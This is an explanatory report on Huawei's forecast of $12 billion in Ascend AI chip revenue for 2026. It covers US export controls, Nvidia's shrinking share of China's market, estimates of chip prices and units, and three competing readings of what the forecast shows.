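# Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in Ascend AI chip revenue for 2026

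## Huawei, Nvidia and China's AI chip market before 2026

Huawei Technologies is an electronics company based in Shenzhen, China, and best known abroad for telecoms equipment and smartphones. Since 2018 it has also sold AI processors under the name Ascend. In May 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nearly all of that business is in China, where the American company Nvidia had long dominated the market and was still the largest seller in 2025. US export rules have affected both companies' positions there.

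### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Customers buy it as a card that fits into a server or as part of a larger system. An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and using the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers billions of times. An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these multiplications in parallel.

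The research group Epoch AI divides an AI chip into two main parts. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores the data and feeds it to the logic die. HBM is a stack of memory dies right beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of very short wires. It is much faster than ordinary memory, which connects to the processor through a circuit board.

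AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, the chips process an enormous body of text or images and adjust the model's weights until its predictions improve. In inference, they run the finished model to answer queries or carry out tasks. A developer trains a leading model once, on tens of thousands of chips working together, while inference continues for as long as people use the model.

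Inference has two stages that place different demands on a chip. In the first, prefill, the chip can process the whole prompt in parallel because all of it is available from the start, and the chip's arithmetic speed sets the limit. In the second, decode, the chip generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it has to fetch the model's weights and the stored data from earlier tokens from memory again, and it does little arithmetic on each byte it fetches.

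A rough calculation shows why memory speed matters so much during decode, when a model generates tokens. Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads all of them for every token. If the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, one user gets at best about 40 tokens a second. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit falls to about 16. Faster arithmetic would not raise either limit. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each read of the weights, but they don't eliminate it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), by Huawei engineers Zuo, Lin and colleagues, describes training as typically limited by computing and decode as often limited by memory bandwidth.

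Huawei, like Nvidia, designs its chips and has other companies, called foundries, manufacture them. The most advanced foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan, and the leading one in mainland China is SMIC. The memory comes from other companies, chiefly Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. A foreign government has much more power to stop a factory from making Huawei's chips than to stop Huawei from designing them.

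### The loss of TSMC

Huawei launched the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019, according to rotating chairman Eric Xu's keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its export rules to any company, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The rules covered the foundry TSMC, which took no new Huawei orders after 15 May, as Frumusanu reported in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (2020). The department allowed shipments of goods already in production until 14 September, according to the law firm Orrick's client note *Commerce Department Expands Export Controls Regarding Huawei* (2020).

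Ascend chips nevertheless continued to contain TSMC silicon. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights found an advanced TSMC processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip, Fortune (2024) reported. Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), by Patel, Nishball and Xie of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, which would help reconcile the finding with Huawei's denial. The paper puts the total at 2.9 million dies across 2024 and 2025, enough for some 800,000 Ascend 910B chips and just over a million of its successor, the 910C. SMIC could also make these chips, but TSMC made the large majority.

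Huawei's 2025 Ascend chips were designed in China but made largely from foreign parts. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory in the 910C. Huawei had stockpiled both, but those supplies were finite.

### Nvidia's weakened chips and its share of the market

Washington also restricted what Nvidia could sell to China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department put export controls on the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, which had the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later the department restricted those versions too, and Nvidia released more chips for China, the most important of which was the H20. The H20 was an H100 with fewer computing cores but fast memory, so it was weak for training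 but still quite good at inference, especially decode.

In December 2024 the US extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all of China. The rule also affected Huawei, which needed HBM for its own chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, but it reversed the decision in July. Chinese authorities soon told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

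Nvidia claimed 95% of the Chinese market before the sanctions. The Wall Street research firm Bernstein put its share at 66% in 2024 and, when H20 sales were about to resume, forecast 54% for 2025, as reported in TipRanks' *Nvidia's China AI Chip Market Share Will 'Fall to 54%,' Says Bernstein*. The market research firm IDC later counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied around 2.2 million of them, or 55%, close to Bernstein's forecast. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports IDC's count, which Reuters reviewed.

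Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million cards, 41% of the total. Huawei shipped about 812,000 of them, roughly a fifth of the market and three times as many as the next-largest Chinese supplier, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. AMD, Nvidia's American rival, had 4%. IDC's shares are based on the number of cards, regardless of speed or price, so they are a poor guide to revenue or computing power supplied.

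By December 2025, Bernstein expected a much steeper fall, with Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market dropping to 8% in 2026 and Huawei holding about half, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025).

### The Ascend 910C and its missing customers

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which puts two compute dies in one package with eight shared stacks of memory. Tech.co's *New Huawei AI Chip Ships to Chinese Customers as Soon as May* describes it as two of the older 910B processors bundled together, and cites Reuters as calling it an evolution rather than a breakthrough.

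In *China's Tech Titans Aren't Buying Huawei Chips Due To Overheating Issues*, Saleem calls the 910C broadly comparable to Nvidia's H100, with 800 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and memory bandwidth of up to 3.2 terabytes a second. By 2025, however, Nvidia had moved on to a new generation, Blackwell, and Patel and colleagues rate the 910C at a third of a Blackwell chip. The 910C also has no direct support for FP8, which stores each number in one byte instead of two and so halves the data a chip has to move. Zuo and colleagues use another one-byte format, INT8, instead and report that the model they tested kept its accuracy.

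China's biggest private buyers mostly stayed away. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Saleem writes that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent had not ordered Huawei's chips in large quantities, and that the 910Cs were going to state-owned companies and local governments instead. The reasons he lists are of rather different kinds:

- The companies had built their systems on CUDA, the software layer through which programs use Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, had fewer features.
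- Most of them compete with Huawei in other businesses and didn't want to depend on it.
- The 910C overheated from time to time, which hurt its reputation for reliability.
- They still had large stocks of Nvidia chips.
- In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips without authorisation could violate US export controls, a serious matter for any company with business abroad.

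This is a secondhand account of anonymous reporting, but Reuters was told much the same by its own industry sources. It reported in March 2026 that Huawei had struggled to sell the 910C in large quantities to big private technology firms, despite a government campaign for domestic chips (*Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

Some of these obstacles were temporary, since stocks of Nvidia chips would run down and Huawei could fix overheating and improve its software. Rivalry with its own customers was harder to fix, and Huawei could not control the American warning. In the meantime, the public sector gave Huawei a market. Local governments were building computing centres across the provinces in 2025, many under an implicit instruction to buy Chinese. Huawei shipped its 812,000 chips largely without orders from the customers who buy the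 most computing.

### Linking many chips: CloudMatrix 384

Huawei connected many chips together to make up for the weakness of each one. In March 2025 it launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a machine with up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Its cloud business rents out computing on these machines under the name CloudMatrix 384, and analysts generally use that name for the hardware too.

The machine fills 16 racks. Twelve hold the 384 Ascends and 192 general-purpose processors, and the other four hold the switches that connect them. Any two chips can exchange data at close to the speed they would get within the same server. Network speed matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Operators have to split it across many, and a faster network reduces the time the chips spend waiting for one another's results.

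Nvidia's competing system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's 384 chips, each a third as fast, are worth about 128 Blackwells. Patel and colleagues credit the Huawei system with 300 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second), almost double the computing power of Nvidia's, and with 3.6 times the memory capacity. It also draws 4.1 times the electricity. They don't think the extra power use matters much in China, which has plenty of generating capacity and a shortage of advanced chips.

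The weakness of linking Ascend chips into one fast system is the shortage of chips. A customer who needs 384 Ascends to beat 72 Nvidia Blackwells uses up the supply quickly.

Most of the evidence on how well the machine works in practice comes from Huawei. Zuo and colleagues ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on it and measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip in the decode stage, compared with an average of 1,850 per Nvidia H800 in DeepSeek's own service. That is a good result for Huawei, but it compares a tuned test by the manufacturer with an average from a live service.

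By September 2025 Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these machines for over 20 customers in sectors including internet services, telecoms and manufacturing. If full, 300 machines would hold about 115,000 chips, a modest part of the year's shipments.

### The roadmap of September 2025

Xu gave that count in his keynote at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference, in Shanghai on 18 September 2025. He also announced a schedule for the next three years of Ascend chips. *Huawei Connect 2025*, a note by the market research firm Forrester, lists their main specifications.

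| Chip | Due | Speed at 8-bit precision | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | 1 petaflop | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 1 petaflop | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 2 petaflops | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 4 petaflops | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The chips in the first two rows use the same compute die with different memory to suit the two stages of inference. Xu presented the 950PR, which has cheaper and slower memory, as a chip for prefill and for the recommendation systems of shops and social media. The 950DT has faster memory and is for decode and training.

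Huawei's plan doubles computing speed with each new Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit precision. By that estimate, the Ascend 960 would match the H100 at the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia began shipping that chip in 2022.

Xu said Huawei had no access to the most advanced manufacturing processes and had therefore concentrated on connecting chips, an effort it began in 2019. He had told the previous year's conference that mainland China would trail in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) reports that he also told reporters that clusters of weaker chips of Huawei's own design would have to provide the computing power that sanctions had put out of reach.

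The systems on Huawei's roadmap are therefore very large. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 950DT chips, and Xu said it would deliver 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144 system that Nvidia planned for the same year. Huawei also intends to join 64 SuperPoDs into one cluster, which would take more than 520,000 chips, nearly two thirds of the number of Ascend chips that IDC counted in China in 2025.

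## What was reported and what the $12 billion counts

The Financial Times reported in *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* (1 May 2026) that Huawei expected its AI chips to bring in about $12 billion that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The estimate was based on orders Huawei had already received, mostly for the Ascend 950PR, which had entered mass production in March. The Ascend 950DT was due in the fourth quarter.

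The newspaper attributed this to two people with knowledge of the matter. It did not say whether they worked for Huawei, a customer or a supplier, and Huawei did not respond to its request for comment. Arámburo relayed the numbers for Reuters the same day in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*, but noted that the agency could not immediately verify them. Other outlets then repeated the numbers, so the many articles that mention $12 billion are not independent confirmation.

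The Financial Times put the growth at "at least 60 per cent". A rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion is exactly 60%, so $12 billion seems to have been the low end of what the sources expected. The sources said the forecast could rise if Huawei increased production faster than planned, so they apparently saw production, more than demand, as the limit on the year's revenue.

The newspaper also cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese suppliers would sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026. Huawei's $12 billion would be 57% of that. Huawei shipped 49% of Chinese suppliers' cards in 2025, by IDC's count, so the size of the forecast is plausible if Huawei and Morgan Stanley define AI chip revenue the same way.

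### What "AI chip revenue" might include

The Financial Times did not define AI chip revenue. If Huawei counts sales of whole systems such as SuperPoDs, whose price also covers networking and other parts, $12 billion corresponds to far fewer chips than if it counts only cards.

It is also unclear how the forecast converts orders into revenue. A company normally books revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so a chip ordered in April 2026 and delivered in January 2027 counts as 2027 revenue. Customers can also cancel orders, and in a shortage some order extra chips to keep their place in the queue. If the $7.5 billion for 2025 is completed sales and the $12 billion is orders in hand, the 60% figure doesn't measure revenue growth.

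Huawei's cloud business also uses its chips, and a group's accounts exclude sales between its divisions. A chip that Huawei keeps therefore brings in rental income over several years and is never recorded as a chip sale, though outside estimates of production still count it. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has committed tens of thousands of its processors to building a community of software developers, a small number compared with a year's output. The number of chips the cloud business uses is a bigger unknown.

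### The price of a 950PR

Sources told Reuters in March that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to a report carried by BNN Bloomberg. They put the price at about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) per card, or about 70,000 yuan for a premium version with faster memory. At those prices, the shipments would be worth 37.5 to 52.5 billion yuan, or $5.2 to $7.2 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used.

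Huawei would have to sell only the premium version to reach the top of that range. That version may not be a 950PR, because the only 950 with fast memory on Huawei's September 2025 roadmap was the 950DT. The lower end is the better estimate for the 950PR at its original price.

Five people with direct knowledge of the orders told The Information that the price of the 950PR had risen 20% within weeks, as Chinese technology companies ordered hundreds of thousands of chips ahead of the release of DeepSeek's V4 model. That would take the price from 50,000 yuan to 60,000. Later in the year, Reuters reported in an article carried by the radio station WDEZ that a 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan, up from roughly 60,000 at the start of the year. Reuters linked the increase to the rising price of memory, which makes up a large part of an accelerator's production cost. The market research firm TrendForce,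 citing the same Reuters report, adds that the price of the older 910C had risen from around 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000.

Two Reuters reports give different prices for a 950PR early in the year, 50,000 yuan and 60,000 yuan. The lower figure may have been Huawei's planned list price and the higher one what buyers paid. If some of those buyers went through dealers, Huawei didn't receive all of that money.

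The Financial Times' claim that most of the orders were for the 950PR fits the raised price of 60,000 yuan per card but not the original 50,000, if orders are measured by value and Huawei ships 750,000 cards. At Huawei's exchange rate for the end of 2025, 6.99 yuan to the dollar, that many cards would come to $6.4 billion at the raised price, or 54% of the forecast, and $5.4 billion at the original price, or 45%.

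### Revenue per chip

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. It notes that the 2026 figure is close to what Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. Dividing each year's Ascend revenue by these estimates gives about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026.

The mix of chips can explain why the average falls while prices rise. The 950PR started out at little more than half the price of a 910C, and it makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Both averages are low, however. At $8,000 a chip, Huawei would earn slightly more than the original price of a bare 950PR card and much less than the price of a 910C, which leaves almost no room for revenue from servers, switches and cables. Either the $12 billion is mainly for chips and cards, or Huawei expects to deliver far fewer than 1.5 million of them.

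Pricing each type of chip separately gives a more careful check. Epoch AI derives its 2026 mix of chips from the memory available for each type. It knows of no authoritative price for the 950DT, so it assumes $20,000. The other prices below are the earliest ones reported for 2026, converted at 6.99 yuan to the dollar.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Price per chip | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 50,000 yuan ($7,150) | $5.4 billion |
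| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 90,000 yuan ($12,900) | $5.5 billion |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | $20,000 (assumed) | $6.4 billion |
| Total | 1.5 million | | $17.3 billion |

The total is 44% higher than the forecast. At the later prices of 80,000 and 110,000 yuan for the first two chips, the total would be nearly $22 billion.

### Why the sum comes out above $12 billion

Much of the gap could come from the 950DT. It accounts for $6.4 billion of the total, more than the $5.3 billion gap, and was not yet on sale when the Financial Times published its report. A fourth-quarter launch leaves little time for deliveries before the year ends. If Huawei delivered all the 950PRs and 910Cs in the table but only about 55,000 950DTs, its revenue would be $12 billion.

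The 950PR could also run late, since Reuters' sources expected full shipments only in the second half of the year. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of wafer production to the packaged chip. On that schedule, a chip finished on 31 December would have entered production around the end of April.

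Epoch AI's price figure of $20,000 for the 950DT may also be too high. If the premium card that Reuters' sources described in March was the 950DT, its price was 70,000 yuan, or about $10,000. The total would then drop to $14.1 billion, even if no deliveries were late.

Huawei probably also receives less per chip than the reported prices suggest, because there was a similar gap in 2025. Epoch AI's memory calculation for late 2024 and 2025 uses about 300,000 of the older 910B and 610,000 of the 910C. If a 910C sold for 90,000 yuan and a 910B, which has half the silicon, sold for half as much, the average price would be about 75,000 yuan, or $10,750. That is about 15% more than the $9,400 implied by the Financial Times' figure for 2025. The 950DT can't explain the 2025 gap because Huawei had not launched it yet. Discounts for large buyers, chips that Huawei kept for its own cloud, or tax could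 explain it. If the reported prices include China's 13% value-added tax, that part is not revenue for Huawei.

A gap of the same proportion in 2026 would reduce the $14.1 billion to about $12.3 billion. That is close to the forecast with all 1.5 million chips delivered on time, but it depends on guessed prices for the 910B and the 950DT.

Huawei may also have planned on fewer chips. At the prices in the table, $12 billion pays for just over a million. In 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited people familiar with Huawei's plans, who put 2026 output at about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. The 910C and the 950 series each use two compute dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. Revenue of $12 billion would then average $15,000 a chip, enough to include some servers and networking. But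 that plan predates the large orders for the 950PR, so the higher count in the Wall Street Journal's report is probably the better guide.

The remaining explanation is that Huawei was being cautious. The forecast counted only orders received by about the end of April, with eight months of the year left. If JP Morgan's estimate is right, though, later orders could not have added many chips to the year's output, because production of their wafers would have started too late. Huawei could still beat the forecast if more of the chips already in production worked than it had assumed, or if it charged more for them. It would gain from the later price rises only on orders whose price it had not already fixed.

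The price and timing of the 950DT matter most and could together explain the entire gap. The reported prices and unit estimates are consistent with $12 billion but too imprecise to confirm it.

### Huawei's accounts and the news since May

AI chips are still a small part of Huawei's business. Huawei (2026) reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025, about $126 billion at its year-end exchange rate, and a net profit of 68 billion yuan. The $7.5 billion from AI chips would be 6% of that revenue, and $12 billion would be 9.5%.

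If the forecast holds, AI chips would add more revenue in 2026 than the whole company added in 2025. The forecast increase of $4.5 billion is about 31 billion yuan, or 3.6% of Huawei's 2025 revenue. Pan and Chen, reporting the annual results for Reuters, put the company's 2025 growth at 2.2%, or roughly 19 billion yuan. They also reported that revenue from cloud computing fell.

Huawei published its half-year results on 31 August 2026. According to Reuters' *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026), revenue rose 9.6% to 467.8 billion yuan. The company said all its businesses had grown but gave no breakdown, so the results don't show whether AI chips were on course for $12 billion. The increase was about 41 billion yuan in six months, more than AI chips are forecast to add in the whole year. Other businesses must have contributed much of it, especially as most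 950PR shipments were still to come.

Net profit fell 36% over the same period, to 23.8 billion yuan. Research and development spending rose by a quarter, and Huawei's production costs grew faster than its revenue. A source close to the company told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that higher prices for components such as memory chips had reduced profits (Yicai Global, *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending*, 2026). Ascend cards need a lot of memory, so part of what Huawei gains from charging more for them goes to its suppliers, and it could reach $12 billion in AI chip revenue while earning less on each card than it had planned.

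Huawei said the first half had gone as forecast, but that it was reviewing its full-year outlook because of external uncertainty and higher input costs. Both statements covered the whole company, not just AI chips. No revised forecast for AI chips appears to have come out between May and early December 2026.

In September, Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had brought forward parts of its Ascend roadmap at Huawei Connect 2026 and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. A week later, Somala and Bye (2026) summarised the Epoch AI study that contains the estimate of 1.5 million chips in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* With supply short and prices rising, late or missing chips could keep Huawei below $12 billion, but weak demand is unlikely to.

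## Three views of what the forecast shows

People who accept the $12 billion forecast can still disagree about what it shows. Huawei's managers describe a lasting change in which Chinese chips replace Nvidia's in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that US policy had given away the Chinese market. Epoch AI studied Huawei's supply and found that the company can't make enough chips, largely because export controls keep it from getting the best tools and memory. All three were discussing the market in general, so applying their views to the $12 billion forecast is an inference. The disagreement matters for policy because the views imply different results if Nvidia could sell freely in China again.

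### Lasting replacement

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, made the case for lasting replacement on 17 September 2026, when he and Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, took questions from journalists at Huawei Connect. An English summary followed in a press release on 30 September, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published the answers at length in *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* ("Eric Xu: Huawei Ascend's share in China has passed Nvidia's", 2026).

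Xu's claim was more careful than the headline. He said Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia according to data Huawei had collected. *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), another Chinese summary, quotes him as saying only that Ascend "should" have overtaken Nvidia. He did not say whether he meant chips, revenue or computing power.

Nvidia still led in the first half of 2026, with 34% of China's data-centre accelerators to Huawei's 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Its lead had been far larger in 2025. Reuters' sources expected Huawei to ship most of its 950PR chips in the second half of 2026, so Huawei could have passed Nvidia by the time Xu spoke.

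Xu's main argument was about security of supply. He said that self-sufficiency in chips was inevitable for an industrial country of 1.4 billion people, and that its people would not let others decide whether they could buy a product. Chinese chips might be less advanced, he said, but their supply was assured. In 母's version, he also complained about suppliers who offer a chip one day and refuse to sell it the next. Nvidia's Chinese customers had a similar experience with the H20 in 2025.

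This reasoning predates the 950 series. In 2024 Xu told Huawei Connect that China could sustain its computing power only with manufacturing processes available to it, and he repeated the point in the 2025 keynote that Huawei published. If he is right, buyers will accept slower chips so that they can order more of them next year. A company that has rewritten its software for Ascend and trained its engineers on it also has less reason to switch back.

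Liao expected demand to keep growing. He said China would have six or seven leading AI laboratories within two years, each training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. He thought clusters of roughly 200,000 cards were the right size for that work, and Huawei was already deploying and testing one with 256,000. If each laboratory bought 200,000 cards, the total would be 1.2 to 1.4 million, nearly as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

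Xu also said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its 384-chip machines, compared with about 300 deployed a year earlier. He said that early tests of training on the 950DT had gone well, and that he expected Chinese developers to train many of their models on it from 2027. Training matters for this view because Huawei has had the most trouble replacing Nvidia there.

Huawei's managers also think Nvidia's software advantage is shrinking. Liao said that software had been Ascend's main obstacle two years earlier, and that new programming languages and compilers had since made CUDA much less important to leading laboratories. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. According to Zhou's summary in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (2026), he expected the fast pace of AI to weaken advantages such as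 CUDA.

Xu said Huawei lacked the capacity to supply even its Chinese customers, so it had no plan for a full expansion abroad and sold only small quantities to a few countries. The number of 950PRs on the market was still modest. How many AI developers moved to Ascend would depend more on Huawei's chip supply than on persuasion.

He said the shortage was global, and that makers of memory and optical parts were charging high premiums because the industry had not prepared for the growth of AI. He expected supply to meet demand in about 2029, and perhaps later in mainland China. If Huawei really has replaced Nvidia, customers want to buy more than $12 billion worth of its chips, and revenue should rise as factories expand.

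Xu said that large-scale supply of systems with the 950DT would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Few of these chips are therefore likely to count towards the $12 billion forecast.

Morgan Stanley's forecast gives this view some outside support. The bank expects China's AI chip market to reach roughly $67 billion by 2030, with domestic companies supplying about 86% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Chinese suppliers would then have about $58 billion in sales and foreign suppliers about $9 billion. The bank expects $21 billion for Chinese suppliers in 2026, so their sales would grow by nearly 30% a year. However, they could reach that 86% share either because buyers had come to prefer Chinese chips or because buyers could not get Nvidia's.

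### A market given away by policy

Huang argued that Nvidia had been winning in China until the US imposed export controls. In an interview quoted in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), he said Nvidia had been there for 30 years, held about 95% of the market before the controls and was "competing just fine". On a podcast run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, he said, "In China, we have now dropped to zero". He added that US export policy had "already largely backfired" and that giving up a market as large as China made no strategic sense, Tom's Hardware reported.

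Huang's figure of zero is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure of 34% for Nvidia in the first half of 2026. Huang may have meant only Nvidia's own new sales of advanced chips, while IDC may also count products he left out or chips that reached Chinese buyers by other routes. Nvidia's annual report is closer to Huang's account, describing the company as "effectively foreclosed from competing" in China's data-centre market. Nvidia's outlook also assumed no revenue from data-centre chips there. China had once supplied up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

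Huang argued that the controls reduce America's influence over how people build AI, as well as Nvidia's revenue. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the prospect of DeepSeek releasing a model on Huawei's chips first "a horrible outcome for our nation". He feared that developers around the world would then build AI models that ran best on hardware from outside the United States.

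According to Epoch AI, Chinese laboratories that are short of computing power have a strong reason to adapt their programs closely to Ascend chips. As they do so, they find faults in Huawei's software and can tell Huawei early what their next models will need. This feedback could help Huawei improve its chips and software and attract more users. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun, and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

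Beijing also helped close the market. U.S. export controls first stalled sales of Nvidia's H200, and by the time President Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese chips, AP reported. Huang criticized mainly Washington, though he told AP that national security had to come first. His account is consistent with Xu's here, because Beijing can more easily persuade companies to use Chinese chips when they have already lost access to American ones.

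If Huang was right, much of Huawei's $12 billion would have gone to Nvidia in an open market, and Nvidia could win some of it back if policy changed. Washington and Beijing would both have to act, since US permission alone did not restore sales of the H200. Chinese companies that could choose freely would then probably return to Nvidia first for training, where its stronger chips and software matter most.

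Even so, reopening the market might not have reduced Huawei's 2026 revenue much. Huawei already had the orders behind the forecast and more demand than it could supply. Competition from Nvidia would probably have lowered the price of the 950PR before it reduced the number Huawei sold.

How much business Nvidia could recover would also depend on how long the market had been closed. Huang told AP that Nvidia's Chinese competitors had become "giants", which suggests that he did not expect to regain a 95% market share. Each year that Chinese developers build for Ascend makes returning to Nvidia more expensive, so his case for reopening the market also supported doing it soon. He stepped down as chief executive before seeing the result, on 12 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to step down* (2026), and Nvidia said he had also left its board.

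Huang and Xu both had a commercial reason to describe Huawei as a formidable competitor, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. The description could help Xu attract customers and help Huang persuade Washington to let Nvidia compete.

### Controls that work

Epoch AI's study contains the most detailed evidence that the controls are holding Huawei back. It analyzes Huawei's prospects and doesn't advocate for the controls, but its conclusion is close to a supporter's: the controls have not stopped Huawei, but they have made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

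US export controls reduce the total computing power Huawei can produce by limiting both the number of chips it makes and the power of each one. They keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep an advantage of roughly two to one through 2030. Huawei can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon or putting more of them into each package, but both methods raise the risk that a defect ruins an expensive chip. Controls on high-bandwidth memory also limit how many chips Huawei can finish.

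Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also expects Nvidia's lead in single-chip performance to grow in 2027, because Nvidia releases new generations faster than Huawei does. But Nvidia's lead in total output may shrink, from about 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028, if only Ascend chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory are counted.

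Supporters of the controls see Huawei's full order book as a sign that the controls are working, because customers want more Ascends than Huawei can make. Washington restricted the technology on national security grounds, and Epoch AI notes that chips and the machines that make them determine how much computing power each country can use for AI. If the aim is to limit that computing power in China, the policy should be judged by how many chips Chinese developers end up with, and Nvidia's lost sales are a cost of the policy.

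Some of Xu's remarks in September support this argument. He told the journalists that the main American AI companies had more computing power than Chinese ones, and that perhaps only the American companies knew how far their models had advanced. He said Chinese developers still had to speed up. His admission that Huawei could not supply its home market also supports the argument, although he blamed a worldwide shortage and the argument's supporters would blame the controls.

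The dispute between Huang and the supporters depends heavily on what one more Nvidia chip in China would do. Huang's argument is strongest if that chip replaces an Ascend, because Huawei then loses money and users. But as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, the chip would mostly add to China's total computing power. Huang could answer that lower prices and fewer committed developers would still hurt Huawei over time. A supporter could accept that and still prefer to limit China's computing power now, while AI is improving quickly.

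The two sides are also partly discussing different rules. Huang objected to limits on selling finished chips, which removed Huawei's strongest competitor. Most of Epoch AI's evidence concerns limits on machines and memory, which restrict what Huawei can produce. A government could allow Nvidia to sell chips to China and still block lithography machines, so evidence that the limits on machines and memory work does not show whether the limits on chip sales are wise.

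The controls have gaps. Huawei obtained TSMC silicon through another company, and Epoch AI's estimates include smuggled memory, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could ever close the gap with Nvidia. Huawei also plans to fit more transistors into Ascend chips from 2030 by stacking pieces of silicon, and much of the equipment for stacking is outside the controls. The uncontrolled tools are enough for two layers, while the controlled ones matter more for improving yield and adding further layers.

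Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up, but probably not by 2030. Supporters of the export controls can count that as several years gained. Huang objected that China is using those years to build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

### The questions that divide them

Much of the evidence fits more than one view. Strong demand for the 950PR, for instance, could come from satisfied customers or from customers with nothing else to buy. Five questions help to separate them:

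- **How firm are the orders?** Large private companies that keep buying after their first deliveries would be good evidence of lasting replacement. Orders that buyers placed in a rush, during a shortage, are weaker evidence.
- **Did the buyers have a choice?** If they could have bought the H200 and took Ascends anyway, Huang's explanation loses much of its force. If one government or the other stopped them, $12 billion says little about which chip they prefer.
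- **How hard is it to change software?** A difficult move from CUDA to CANN protects Nvidia at first. Once a customer has made the move, the same difficulty protects Huawei.
- **How much can Huawei make?** Xu expects production to grow until it meets demand. Epoch AI expects limits on manufacturing and memory to keep Huawei far behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade.
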